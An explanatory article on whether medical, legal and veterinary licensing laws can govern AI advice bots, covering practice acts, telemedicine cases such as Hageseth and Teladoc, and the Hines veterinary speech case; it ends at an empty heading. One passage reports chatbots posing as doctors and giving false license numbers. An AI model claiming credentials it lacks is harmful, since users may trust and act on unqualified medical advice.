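# Professional licensing and client-relationship rules as a way to govern AI advice bots

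## What a professional license controls, and whom

Under professional licensing, a government reserves certain work for people who have proved their qualifications to it. In the United States, the states do most of the licensing. Each state reserves medicine, law, pharmacy, veterinary medicine and many other occupations for license holders, and punishes anyone else who does the work. License holders owe duties to each patient or client they take on, such as keeping that person's secrets and putting that person's interests ahead of their own.

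Legislatures wrote licensing laws for human practitioners, but millions of people now take medical and legal questions to AI systems instead. An advice bot is an AI system that answers such questions directly. Examples include general chatbots like ChatGPT, companion apps that play a doctor, and programs that renew prescriptions. These systems normally have no license and no legally recognized relationship with the people they advise. Whether licensing law applies to them, and which company or person it holds responsible, depends on how the statutes work.

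### The parts of a practice act

A practice act is a statute that defines the work reserved for a profession and forbids anyone without a license to do it. Every state has one for medicine. These acts have much in common, and the Federation of State Medical Boards maintains model guidelines that, according to its *Report of the Board of Directors*, prompt legislatures to review their acts. New York's act is a convenient example because its key provisions are short.

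New York State Education Department's *Article 131* defines practicing medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing" for an illness, an injury or any other bodily condition. The definition does not mention payment, a clinic or harm. Read literally, it covers an uncle who tells his niece over dinner that her rash is eczema. States accept this breadth because nobody prosecutes people for such casual advice to family.

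Only a person with a license or other authorization may practice medicine or use the title "physician". A companion statute covering all the licensed professions sets the penalties. Unlicensed practice means doing reserved work without the required license. The New York State Education Department's *Article 130, Subarticle 4* makes this a class E felony, the state's lowest grade of felony. Offering to practice without a license, or helping an unlicensed person to practice, is also a class E felony. For legal work, the offense is usually called the unauthorized practice of law, or UPL.

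The same provisions forbid holding out, which means presenting oneself as licensed or as a member of the profession, regardless of what advice one then gives. New York makes it a felony to hold oneself out as able to practice, and a misdemeanor to use a protected title. FindLaw's *Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery* (2025) lists four separate offenses in Pennsylvania. One is practicing medicine, and the other three concern how people present themselves: purporting to practice it, claiming authority to practice through a title such as "doctor of medicine", and claiming that authority in any other way.

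A state can enforce its licensing law before anyone is harmed. A New York prosecutor needs to prove only one prohibited act or one instance of holding out. The state can also seek a court injunction, or it can issue a cease-and-desist order and, after a hearing, impose civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation and order restitution. Pennsylvania's act expressly lets the state get an injunction without showing that any individual was injured. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed in its suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, quotes this provision.

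New York exempts specific people and activities from its medical licensing requirement. Hospital residents, interns and medical students may practice under supervision. A doctor from a neighboring state who lives near the border may treat patients in the vicinity if the doctor has no office or place to receive calls in New York. A visiting team's doctor may treat its athletes from five days before a sanctioned event until three days after it. Emergency help and the practice of a church's religious tenets are also exempt. The list does not include software or general health information.

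The last part is the licensing board, the state body that admits people to a profession, disciplines them and acts against unlicensed practice. New York splits these jobs. A board for medicine with at least twenty physicians advises the Education Department on licensing, and a separate conduct board handles discipline. Elsewhere, as FSMB explains, some boards are independent and hold all the powers, while others sit inside a larger agency. To get a New York license, an applicant needs a medical degree, experience, a passing exam score and good moral character, and must ordinarily be at least twenty-one. A model might pass the exam, but it would have trouble meeting the other requirements. The American Medical Association, the country's main doctors' organization, has adopted a policy on whether AI can be licensed, and the headline of AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* gives the answer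 as "Not AI".

### Duties that come with the license

Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Education Law Section 6503* (2014), a license gives its holder the right to practice and to use the professional title, and makes the holder subject to discipline for misconduct. New York State Senate's *Definitions of professional misconduct* (2026) lists about fifty kinds of misconduct, including repeated negligence, revealing a patient's information without consent, abandoning a patient who needs immediate care, and failing to keep accurate records. Doctors also may not exploit a patient by promoting goods or drugs for their own or a third party's gain, help unlicensed people do work reserved for license holders, or delegate professional tasks to someone they know to be unqualified.

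The sanctions are all designed for people with careers. New York State Senate's *Penalties for professional misconduct* (2014) lists penalties ranging from censure through retraining and suspension to revocation, with fines of up to $10,000 per charge and up to 500 hours of public service.

Many of these duties are owed to a particular patient, so it matters when someone becomes a patient. The professional relationship is the legal tie between a professional and a patient or client that creates duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. Under the AMA's ethics code (*Patient-Physician Relationships*, 2026), it begins when a physician starts to serve a patient's medical needs, usually at the patient's request, though in an emergency it can begin without consent. Texas law is similar, according to HCMS's *Patient-Physician Relationship*, a guide from the Harris County Medical Society in Houston.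 The relationship depends on a mutual intention, express or implied, that the doctor will treat the patient with proper skill, and a doctor can be liable for malpractice only if the relationship exists.

Conversation alone can create a professional relationship with a client or patient. Pope's *Treatment Relationship Reading Packet* includes four court decisions on how that relationship forms, and this happened in two of them. In *Togstad v. Vesely* (1980), a Minnesota woman spent less than an hour with a lawyer discussing a possible malpractice suit over her husband's paralysis. He told her he did not think she had a case. She paid no fee and signed nothing, and the time limit for suing passed. The state's highest court held that she had been his client and upheld a verdict of about $650,000. In *Adams v. Via Christi* (2001), the mother of a pregnant woman with abdominal pain called a Kansas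 family doctor one evening. The daughter was his former patient, and he said the pain was not unusual. She died of a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Kansas's supreme court held that the call was enough to create a doctor-patient relationship.

An advice bot has conversations like these all day, many of them longer and more detailed. But the definitions are written for conversations in which one party holds a license. If no physician or lawyer takes part, the user may get advice without being owed the duties that usually come with it. Veterinary law requires a veterinarian-client-patient relationship (VCPR) before any diagnosis or prescription, but in most professions the relationship results from giving advice.

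The misconduct list binds "any licensee", while everyone else faces only the ban on unlicensed practice. This matters for advice bots because nearly all the detail about how to treat a patient properly is in the rules for license holders. A practice act lets the state stop an unlicensed company from practicing medicine, but it sets no standard for how well the company must practice, because it prohibits the company from practicing at all. Consumer protection, privacy and negligence law may fill some of the gap, but they are not licensing rules.

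### Where software fits badly

The bans apply to a "person" or to "anyone", which includes companies. New York State Senate's *Person* (2014), a general rule for interpreting the state's statutes, extends the word to corporations. A language model is neither a human being nor a corporation. To apply a ban to a bot's advice, a state therefore has to argue that the company itself practices medicine, using the bot as its instrument. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, describes Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI this way. Charging the company with helping an unlicensed practitioner looks harder, because on a literal reading the practitioner must be a *person*, and the bot is not one.

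The company can reply that it supplies software and that the user's prompts produced the words. Sometimes several parties could count as the practitioner, such as the developer of the model, the firm that built an app on it and the user who wrote the instructions for a "doctor" character. Practice acts have no ready way to divide responsibility among them.

Scale is another problem. Licensing rests on the assumption that a bad practitioner can harm only as many people as they have time to see, and that removing the practitioner ends the harm. A fault in a model can recur in every conversation until the company fixes it, and the fix can then reach every user at once. Penalties also depend heavily on how a hearing officer counts violations. A maximum of $5,000 per violation is serious for a man treating patients in his back room. If a bot told 10,000 New Yorkers that it was a physician, its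 operator would face up to $50 million if the officer counted each conversation separately, but at most $5,000 if the officer counted the whole product as one violation.

A professional license applies only within a state's borders, but one AI model serves every state at once. Even a doctor who lives just across the state line needed a specific exemption in New York's law. The law firm Cooley (2026) advises platforms to map the law of every state in which they operate before launching health features, then build to either the strictest state's standard or an emerging national framework. If platforms choose the strictest standard, one state could shape the product everywhere. A national framework may be some way off. The state boards' federation announced a workgroup in May 2026 to draft model guidelines on AI tools "used in the practice of medicine", a phrase that fits a tool that assists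 a doctor better than a chatbot with no doctor involved.

Licensing rules are hardest to apply to the advice itself. A medical encyclopedia can explain what a drug does without being considered unlicensed practice. Individualized advice, which is fitted to the facts of one person or animal, is much closer to what practice acts reserve for license holders. New York's definition of medicine does not make this distinction explicitly, so courts and regulators have had to make it. The best-known New York decision concerns the practice of law. Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, sold a book of forms and instructions called *How to Avoid Probate!*, and the local bar association tried to stop him. In 1967 the state's highest court sided with Dacey, adopting a dissenting judge's view that a book sold to the general public involves no relationship of trust with a particular reader.

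The distinction between general information and individualized advice worked fairly well when the information came in books and the advice came from people. An advice bot provides both in the same conversation, and can move from one to the other when the user adds a single fact. Users often individualize the conversation themselves by sharing an age, a lab result or a photograph. Courts could look at whether the system used those facts, whether it made a recommendation, and whether the user had reason to rely on it, though none of these tests draws a clear line.

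### Is licensing worth having?

The classic argument for licensing is that patients cannot judge the quality of the care they are buying. They lack the knowledge to tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, and by the time they see the results it may be too late to change doctors. A license sets a minimum standard in advance, and a board can remove people who fall below it. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). FSMB's teaching material on medical regulation quotes the Court on the "careful preparation" that medicine demands and the "protection of society".

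Dent's story also illustrates the case against licensing. He had practiced for years and held a diploma from a college of "eclectic" medicine, a rival school of botanical remedies, but the state board refused to recognize the diploma. Barriers to entry reduce supply, which raises prices and leaves some people with nobody to consult. The people who control entry often benefit from restricting it. The New York State Senate's *State board for professional medical conduct; proceedings* requires at least 85 percent of the physicians on the state's conduct board to come from the nominees of medical societies and similar bodies. There is a decent reason for this, since other doctors are best placed to recognize bad medicine, but those doctors would also lose business to a cheaper substitute.

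The evidence on prices mostly favors the critics. *Occupational Licensing* (2015), a review by the White House with the Treasury and Labor departments, found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of eleven studies and with better quality in only two of twelve. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), by Morris Kleiner and colleagues, examined state limits on what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor. It found that tighter limits raised the price of a routine child checkup by 3 to 16 percent, and it found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

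The best evidence on the other side is older and concerns a more basic question. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), by D. Mark Anderson and colleagues, compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Licensing cut maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent.

These findings can be reconciled because the studies make different comparisons. The nurse practitioner study compares strict rules with somewhat looser ones, among people who all had professional training. The midwife study compares some requirement with none. A reasonable reading is that an initial requirement can improve safety, while further requirements mostly raise prices. Advice bots fit neither case well. Like the early midwives, they face no entry requirement. But they are very cheap and available at any hour, so a ban could reduce access far more than rules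 on nurse practitioners do. None of these studies measured what happens when the unlicensed alternative is software.

### One question about a dose, answered four ways

Suppose a New Yorker with high blood pressure takes 10 milligrams of lisinopril, a common drug for the condition, once a day. She asks an advice bot whether she should take more.

In version (a), the bot replies that adult doses commonly range from 10 to 40 milligrams a day, that doctors adjust the dose according to blood pressure and kidney function, and that she should ask her own doctor. This is general information, like that in a leaflet, and it probably triggers no licensing rule. A state that tried to forbid it would also face the constitutional protection of speech, the subject of *Chiles v. Salazar*.

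In version (b), she types in two weeks of readings and her latest kidney test, and the bot recommends 20 milligrams. This is individualized advice about treating a disease, which fits the ordinary meaning of the statute. The state could accuse the company of practicing without a license. The company would answer that a suggestion is not a prescription and that the decision remained hers. That answer has some force, but she already has the tablets and can follow the advice by taking two. If she came to harm, she could sue for negligence and might invoke negligence per se, the doctrine that violating a safety statute can establish carelessness or create a presumption of it. A malpractice claim would be harder without a professional relationship. Federal regulators might also ask whether the software is a medical device.

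In version (c), the bot adds that it is a licensed physician. That is holding out, and it would be unlawful whatever the quality of the advice, even attached to the harmless reply about dose ranges. It is also the simplest violation to prove, because a screenshot may be enough. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes a test in which a reporter presented symptoms to AI characters. Bots on five sites supplied false Pennsylvania license numbers when prompted. In some cases the reporter had first written the description that generated the doctor, and an operator would raise that fact in its defense. The violation may also be the easiest to fix, because a company can block the claim without changing the medical advice.

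In version (d), the bot sends a renewal of her prescription to a pharmacy. New York's definition explicitly includes prescribing, so without special permission this looks like the clearest case of unlicensed practice. It also involves a second profession, because a pharmacist must decide whether the order is valid before filling it. A doctor who signs renewals without really reviewing them is subject to the misconduct rules. Utah has made special permission available through a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that conditionally suspends or softens named rules for one company's AI pilot. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the resulting refill program as a test of whether AI should take over work that only doctors could do until now.

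### Five questions for any case

Disputes about advice bots involve different professions, statutes and courts, and readers can easily mistake a lawsuit for a rule or a rule for a result. Five questions help distinguish lawsuits, rules and results.

1. Whom does the rule bind? It may be a license holder, the company that runs the bot, the developer of the underlying model, or a user.
2. What act triggers it? Giving individualized advice, claiming a license and issuing a prescription are separate acts, and a company can stop one while continuing another.
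3. Who can enforce it? A licensing board, an attorney general and an injured user have different powers and different reasons to act. Some rules leave the user with no claim at all.
4. What remedy follows? An injunction can stop a practice, damages compensate for a past injury, and revocation works only on somebody with a license to lose.
5. What changed in the product? A company that loses or settles might block dosage questions, remove a doctor character, add a line of small print, or pay and change nothing.

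## Telemedicine: doctors who prescribe without meeting the patient

Telemedicine is medical care from a distance, by video, phone, message or web form. Long before chatbots, states had to decide which license a remote doctor needs and how much contact the doctor must have with a patient before prescribing. States have stayed strict about licensing, but many have relaxed the rules on contact.

### Medicine happens where the patient is

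A doctor in Denver who treats someone in Los Angeles by video is practicing medicine in California, and normally needs a California license. Under one California statute, as Kline (2007) notes in *Hageseth v. Superior Court*, a doctor outside the state who uses any medium to diagnose or prescribe for a person in California is practicing there. A remote doctor therefore has to find out where the patient is. Alabama requires doctors to ask for the city and state before a telehealth visit, according to *Online Prescribing*, a survey of state rules by the Center for Connected Health Policy.

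The rule lets each state vet whoever treats its residents, but a doctor with patients in thirty states may need thirty licenses. California makes an exception for a doctor elsewhere who consults with a California doctor, as long as the outside doctor does not take ultimate authority over the patient's care. By 2007 a few states, including Alabama and Tennessee, had also adopted special licenses for practicing across state lines, based on a model law from the Federation of State Medical Boards.

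The most important relief is now the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, an agreement among states to speed up licensing for doctors already licensed in another member state. According to *Information for Physicians*, published by the commission that runs the compact (IMLCC), a doctor must hold a full, unrestricted license in a member state and have a tie to that state, such as a home there. That state checks her record and issues a letter of qualification, which she uses to apply elsewhere. The application fee is $700. The commission told the Medical Board of California (2026) that the compact itself issues no licenses, so each state still grants its own.

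The first compact license, in April 2017, went to a Wisconsin doctor who wanted to practice in Colorado. States issued 3,633 in March 2026 alone, according to the AMA's *What's the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact?* By August the compact included 44 states, the District of Columbia and Guam, and it accounted for nearly a quarter of all new physician licenses, according to IMLCC (2026). North Carolina joined in January, and the North Carolina Medical Board's *A faster path to NC licensure* (2026) reports an average wait of nine days. The location rule is therefore much easier for doctors to obey than it was. The compact doesn't help an advice bot, because the home state has to verify a medical education and exam results before it issues the letter.

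### The Colorado doctor and the California student

In June 2005 John McKay, a 19-year-old Stanford student, ordered fluoxetine (generic Prozac) from a website based outside the United States. He wrote on the site's questionnaire that he had moderate depression and attention deficit disorder, that he was not suicidal, and that the drug should go to an address in Menlo Park, California. The site passed his answers to JRB Health Solutions, a Florida company with a server in Texas. JRB sent them to Christian Hageseth, a doctor in Fort Collins, Colorado, who wrote the prescription without communicating with McKay. A pharmacy in Mississippi filled it and mailed the drug to California. McKay killed himself several weeks later.

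Prosecutors in San Mateo County charged Hageseth with practicing medicine in California without a license, a felony. His Colorado license was restricted to research and independent medical exams. American Medical News (2006) reported that Hageseth acknowledged the restriction but believed he could still renew existing prescriptions online. But according to Kline's summary, McKay reported on his questionnaire that he had not taken fluoxetine before. The prosecutors called the restriction immaterial because, on their theory, even an unrestricted Colorado license would not have allowed Hageseth to practice in California.

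Hageseth argued that California had no jurisdiction because he had not entered the state during these events, he had no agent there, and his part ended when he wrote the prescription in Colorado. The appeals court rejected this argument in three steps.

1. A California statute from 1872 covers crimes that begin outside the state and are "consummated" inside it, through an agent or "any other means proceeding directly from said defendant". The court read this as a version of an older principle: a state may punish acts done elsewhere if the person intended them to have harmful effects in the state and they did.
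2. The relevant harm was not McKay's death. The licensing law exists to stop people whom California has not vetted from treating its residents, and Hageseth had treated one.
3. Hageseth knew that McKay lived in California and that the drug would go there. The company and the pharmacy in between made no difference, because the pharmacy acted on his prescription.

He also argued that the internet should change the analysis. The court readily dismissed the claim that doctors lacked notice, since any doctor knows that authorizing a prescription is practicing medicine. It took more seriously his argument that prosecutions would deter few people because online prescribers often conceal their names and locations. But investigators could sometimes find such prescribers, as they had in his case.

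The ruling settled only that California could try Hageseth. The state supreme court declined to review it in July 2007. In February 2009 he pleaded no contest to the felony, and UPI (2009) reported that he faced up to a year in jail.

Some lawyers thought the decision went too far. American Medical News (2007) suggested that experts would dispute whether Hageseth could have foreseen that he was practicing in California, which is hard to believe when the form had a California address on it. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, made a better objection: if effects in a state are enough for jurisdiction, everyone online is "subject to everybody's criminal jurisdiction simultaneously". Another post there replied that the proper limit is the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine against state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or burden it too heavily. The objection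 has more force for someone who publishes a web page than for a doctor filling one order. An advice bot is partly like each, since it is open to the world but answers each person separately.

### Teladoc and the face-to-face rule

Teladoc sells remote consultations, mostly through employers. The doctors in its Texas business held Texas licenses even when they lived elsewhere, so they did not have Hageseth's licensing problem. Patients uploaded their medical history, and a doctor read it and called them. A consultation typically cost $40, compared with an average of $145 for an office visit and $1,957 for an emergency room visit.

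The Texas Medical Board objected to the lack of a physical examination. Its 2003 rule required a "proper professional relationship" before prescribing, with a diagnosis reached through accepted practices "such as" a history, an examination and tests. In 2011 the board told Teladoc that the rule required a face-to-face examination. A state appeals court held in 2014 that the board had in effect replaced "such as" with "including", without following the procedure for amending a rule. The board issued an emergency rule in January 2015, which a state court also blocked. In April the board adopted a permanent version requiring a physical examination, in person or at an established medical site, before a doctor could prescribe.

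Teladoc sued in federal court under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. In *Teladoc, Inc., et al. v. Texas Medical Board, et al* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked the rule five days before it was due to take effect. The judge thought Teladoc would probably show that the rule raised prices and reduced access.

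The board's only justification was quality of care, and its evidence was poor. It offered anecdotes of misdiagnosis by telephone and cited a study of Teladoc patients in California. Ateev Mehrotra, one of the study's two researchers, told the court that the board had presented hypotheses from the introduction as findings. The study's data favored Teladoc, with 6 percent of its calls leading to follow-up care, compared with 13 percent of office visits and 20 percent of emergency room visits. These figures don't prove that telephone diagnosis is as good, since people with minor complaints may be more likely to phone, but they are better evidence than anecdotes.

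The injunction was narrower than it sounds because, at that stage, the board chose not to claim the antitrust immunity that state agencies usually have and did not contest that a conspiracy existed.

### Why boards of practitioners can face antitrust claims

Three months before the Texas injunction, the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) had made that immunity much harder to claim. Practicing dentists held six of the North Carolina board's eight seats, and other dentists elected them. When non-dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices. The board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, many of them warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. The state's dental act did not mention whitening, but the non-dentists left the market.

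The Court held, six to three, that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates has immunity only if the state actively supervises it, and that the mere potential for supervision is not enough. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the same market.

In December 2015 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas applied this test to the medical board and refused to dismiss Teladoc's case. Texas courts could ask whether a rule exceeded the board's authority, but not whether it was good policy. Legislative committees could comment on a proposed rule but not veto it. The last general review of the board had been in 2005.

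If a medical board wrote to an AI company to say that its chatbot practices medicine, the letter would look much like the teeth-whitening letters, especially if doctors had first complained about lost business. The board would do better to act through officials who answer to voters, such as an attorney general, whose lawsuit would also leave a judge to decide what counts as medicine.

### Can a questionnaire or a text chat be enough?

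The Texas legislature replaced the face-to-face approach in May 2017. Under the state's *Occupations Code*, a doctor can establish a relationship with a new patient by live video. The doctor can also work from stored information, with or without a phone call, but must then use relevant images or clinical records. Teladoc's doctors read the records and then phone the patient, which seems to meet this requirement. The doctor must meet the same standard of care as in person, and the board may not set a higher one for telemedicine. The code's telemedicine chapter excludes mental health services.

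A telephone call alone was not enough to establish a doctor-patient relationship under the new law. The Texas Medical Board later described telephone-only relationships as a temporary exception during a declared disaster. Text chat is not on the law's list of accepted methods either. Because it is not audiovisual, it probably qualifies only if the doctor also uses images or records.

The Center for Connected Health Policy finds that most states still treat an online questionnaire alone as inadequate, though many no longer require an in-person examination. Veterinary law is often stricter and may require the veterinarian to have seen the animal. California has loosened its rule the most since *Hageseth*. Under its current statute, reproduced by FindLaw, the required examination need not be live and can be a questionnaire, provided the doctor meets the standard of care. That wording could also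 allow a text chat. Hageseth's method might now be lawful for a careful doctor with a California license, although relying on a few lines about depression from a stranger might well fall below the standard.

Missouri's earlier statute did not accept a patient's questionnaire as an interview and examination, but the state changed its law in 2026. According to *Trending in Telehealth* (2026), a monthly survey by the law firm McDermott, the new law accepts a questionnaire if the treating professional reviews it and it contains enough information to substitute for an in-person evaluation. The professional must also work for, or contract with, a business licensed to provide healthcare in Missouri.

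Controlled drugs, such as opioids and stimulants, have tighter rules. Through December 31, 2026, a temporary federal rule lets practitioners prescribe them without an in-person examination, but only after a live interaction. Alabama requires both live audio or video and an in-person encounter within the previous twelve months.

### An AI service with a doctor, and one without

Suppose a woman in St. Louis has the symptoms of a bladder infection and opens an app. A bot asks her twenty questions, writes a summary and suggests an antibiotic. A doctor reads the summary and approves the prescription.

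This service could be legal under Missouri's new law. The bot's questions serve as the questionnaire, and they may work better than McKay's form because a bot can follow up on a worrying answer. The relationship is between the woman and the doctor. The doctor needs a Missouri license and the required business connection, and must send a report to her primary care provider within 14 days if she names one. The review is the weak point, because a doctor who approves a summary every ten seconds has not plausibly reviewed anything, and the company's logs would show that pace. If the doctor is in Colorado with only a Colorado license, the service has the same licensing problem as in *Hageseth*, however good its software is.

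If a bot asks the same questions without a doctor and tells the patient which antibiotic she needs, none of the relaxed rules help, because they all concern what a *licensed practitioner* may do at a distance. Texas, for example, defines telemedicine as care by a physician licensed in the state, or by a health professional under that physician's supervision. Adding video or medical records would not make up for the missing license, and it might make things worse for the company because the advice would be more individualized. The bot also could not validly prescribe the antibiotic without something like the waiver Utah gave Doctronic, an AI prescribing company.

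### Would *Hageseth* reach a model's developer?

California's power to reach a doctor in Colorado extends in part to AI developers elsewhere. A company that runs its own chatbot could not defend itself by pointing to servers in another state. It usually has some idea where its users are from billing details or internet addresses, and if many are in California, it can hardly call an effect there unforeseeable. The question barely arises for companies with headquarters in California.

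But nobody in *Hageseth* doubted that writing a prescription is practicing medicine. The dispute was about where the doctor had done it. With a chatbot, the location is fairly clear, but the state would have to prove that the company's software was practicing medicine, which would be hard, and that the company rather than the user was responsible.

The argument gets weaker as the developer gets further from the patient. Hageseth made a decision about one named person, and everything that followed carried out that decision. A developer that licenses a general model to another firm, which builds a symptom checker on it, has made no decision about any patient, so the advice is probably not a means "proceeding directly from" the developer. The firm running the symptom checker is a much better target. A foreign lab that publishes a model for anyone to download is an even harder target than the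 developer, because it may not know who is using the model, and the state would have to get hold of the lab before it could punish anyone.

Civil remedies may be more useful than prosecution here. Kline describes a Kansas order that barred an online drug seller from prescribing or delivering to people in Kansas unless it had a license there, and required it to state this restriction in its advertisements. A court could order a chatbot's operator to block certain medical functions for users in one state. Such an order would be only as effective as the operator's ability to tell where its users are, and it would not affect copies of the model running on other people's computers.

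## Veterinary medicine: the Hines case and pet advice

Ronald Hines, a retired Texas veterinarian, answered pet owners' questions by email, and Texas punished him because he had not examined the animals. An advice bot similarly takes in a description, perhaps with a photograph, and replies in writing. Hines eventually won in federal court, but he held a license, and the rule he defeated governed how licensed veterinarians take on patients, so his victory is less useful to an AI company than it might seem.

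### The relationship that has to come first

A doctor can create a professional relationship just by giving advice, but a veterinarian must usually have a veterinarian-client-patient relationship (VCPR) with the owner (the client) and the animal (the patient) before diagnosing or treating the animal.

Many states borrow their definition from the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA), the profession's national body. Under AVMA's *Telehealth and the VCPR*, the relationship exists only if all of these conditions hold:

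1. The veterinarian has taken responsibility for clinical judgments about the animal, and the owner has agreed to follow instructions.
2. The veterinarian knows enough to make at least a preliminary diagnosis, from a timely examination or from suitable visits to the place where the animal lives.
3. The veterinarian is available for follow-up, or has arranged emergency coverage and continuing care.
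4. The veterinarian oversees the treatment, the owner's compliance and the outcome.
5. The practice keeps patient records.

Most of the disputes concern the second condition. Site visits are mainly for farms, where a veterinarian may know a dairy herd well without having examined every cow. AVMA's model act does not let a veterinarian form the relationship solely by telephone or other electronic means. AVMA says veterinarians without a VCPR should give only general advice, though they may help in an emergency until someone can see the animal.

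The federal government has its own definition, which a video call cannot satisfy. It applies to orders for medicated feed, some biologics, parts of horse racing, and extralabel drug use, which means using a drug for a species, dose or condition that its label does not cover. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped enforcing the in-person requirement during the pandemic, and the government reinstated it at the end of 2022, according to AVMA's *Telehealth bill advances in California Senate*. The federal definition does not govern veterinary practice in general. Each state can copy, change or ignore it, according to the *Model Regulations* (2023) of the American Association of Veterinary State Boards (AAVSB), the licensing boards' association.

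| Version | How a veterinarian can form the relationship | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| AVMA model | Examination or site visits, never solely by electronic means | Nothing directly; states copy it |
| AAVSB model | Physical or virtual examination, or site visits | Nothing directly; boards adapt it |
| Texas | Examination or site visits, never solely by electronic means | All veterinary practice |
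| California | Examination in person or by live video, or site visits | Prescribing, dispensing and treatment |
| Federal | In-person examination or site visits | Extralabel drugs, medicated feed and a few other uses |

The boards are divided over virtual VCPRs. In 2023, AAVSB's delegates approved the model with a virtual option that requires the veterinarian to tell the owner how to get in-person care and explain the limits of telemedicine. In 2025, they resolved that member boards do not support forming a VCPR solely by virtual means. AAVSB kept the virtual wording because some legislatures allow virtual VCPRs and those states need safeguards.

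A veterinarian in San Diego can prescribe certain drugs to a new dog after a video call, while one in Houston generally has to see the dog in person or visit its home first. The San Diego veterinarian still cannot prescribe a drug for extralabel use after only a video call, because the federal definition of a veterinarian-client-patient relationship governs such use.

### Hines and the Texas board

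Hines got his license in 1966 and had a doctorate in microbiology. Disabled by a spinal injury, he gave up full-time practice in 2002 and started a website about pet care. Readers began to write to him about their own animals. He asked for photographs, lab work and the local veterinarian's records. He never prescribed drugs, and he declined to advise when he thought the animal needed an examination.

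Hines's fee eventually reached $58, which he waived for people who could not pay. He advised more than 700 pet owners and never made over $2,800 in a year, according to the Institute for Justice, the public-interest law firm that represented him. One owner was an aid worker in rural Nigeria who had brought a cat from Scotland and had no veterinarian nearby.

In 2012 the Texas veterinary board told Hines he was breaking the law. He posted a disclaimer saying he could not offer specific diagnosis or treatment, but this did not satisfy the board. Some AI companies rely on similar disclaimers. In 2013 he accepted a reprimand, a year's probation, a stayed suspension and a $500 fine, and agreed to retake the legal part of the licensing exam. Nobody had complained about him. Most of his correspondents lived outside Texas, but he wrote to them from his home in Brownsville. In the AAVSB's view, remote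 practice takes place both where the veterinarian is and where the animal is.

About two weeks later, Hines sued, arguing that the examination rule violated his freedom of speech. The case went three times to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

Hines lost his first appeal, *Hines v. Alldredge* (Higginbotham, 2015). The court treated the rule as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, because it did not dictate what veterinarians said once they had a veterinarian-client-patient relationship (VCPR). The court also rejected his equal protection and due process claims. Texas needed only a rational reason for the rule, and the court thought an examination would plausibly reduce misdiagnosis.

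In 2018 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *NIFLA v. Becerra* that speech does not lose its protection merely because a professional says it. Hines then sued again. The trial court thought the 2015 decision still bound it and dismissed the case, but in 2020 the Fifth Circuit revived the speech claim and sent it back to decide whether Texas was regulating speech or conduct. The trial court decided that Texas was regulating speech, but upheld the rule.

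Hines won the third appeal in September 2024, when the appeals court ordered judgment in his favor in *Hines v. Pardue* (Willett 2024). The Supreme Court declined Texas's request to take the case on April 20, 2026, according to the Institute for Justice.

### Why the emails counted as speech

Texas argued that veterinary practice is a set of skilled actions and that Hines's words were merely part of them. Judge Don Willett thought this label was irrelevant and asked what Hines had done to trigger the law.

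One of the board's examples concerned a bird that had pulled off its leg splint. The owner emailed a video, and Hines replied that the bird needed a splint to recover fully and explained how to make one and put it on. He never touched the bird, and he broke the rule only when he told the owner what he thought. The board did not object to his watching the video or thinking about the leg. Willett relied on a 2010 Supreme Court case about a ban on supporting terrorist groups, in which the Court treated specialized advice to such groups as speech even though the law mostly covered conduct.

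Judge Irma Carrillo Ramirez, who agreed with the result, compared two of Hines's other emails. In one, he told a pigeon's owner how to check the wrap on its injured wing, which the state considered veterinary practice. In the other, he answered a question about an itchy, barking dog by listing several possible diagnoses and mentioning flea and tick products in general terms, which the state did not consider practice. Because officials had to read each email to tell whether Hines had broken the law, Ramirez concluded that the rule depended on the content of his speech, which would subject it to strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Willett left that question open because he thought the rule failed a less demanding test.

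### What Texas could not prove

Intermediate scrutiny is the easier test for a state to pass. The state must show that its rule serves an important interest, that the harm it addresses is real, and that the rule directly reduces that harm without burdening much more speech than necessary. Hines accepted that animal welfare was an important interest but disputed whether the state had met the other requirements.

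Texas had two expert witnesses. Carly Patterson cited studies in which examinations of apparently healthy older pets revealed problems. In one, 11 of 100 cats had a heart murmur. She also described five of her own patients whose problems, in her opinion, a remote consultation would have missed. Lori Teller testified that five of Hines's consultations fell below the standard of care and had "most likely" or "potentially" left the animals worse off, but she admitted that nobody knew whether he had harmed any of them. She had reviewed the literature and found no published reports of substandard virtual care by veterinarians, and no studies comparing remote visits with clinic visits.

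Willett concluded that Texas had shown that examinations were useful, but not that advice without them caused harm. Part of his reasoning is weak. He wrote that a missed diagnosis, unlike a misdiagnosis, "does not actively harm the animal", but a dog can die of an undiagnosed intestinal blockage. The lack of complaints doesn't prove much either, since an owner in Nigeria is unlikely to write to a licensing board in Texas. Still, Texas had the burden of proof, and it had been defending the rule since 2013.

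The rule's design weakened Texas's case. A veterinarian could satisfy the rule by visiting the animal's home without examining the animal, even if the animal was not part of a herd. The statute did not define a "recent" examination. Texas also already let doctors treat human patients remotely, including babies, who, like animals, cannot describe their symptoms.

Hines also suggested milder rules. Texas could require an examination only when reasonable, require the owner's consent, or tell veterinarians to withhold advice when they judged that they could not help without an examination. Texas replied mainly that the board had to enforce the statute as written, which did not explain why the milder rules would fail. Teller already used her own judgment to decide which of her existing patients she could help remotely.

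### How far the ruling goes
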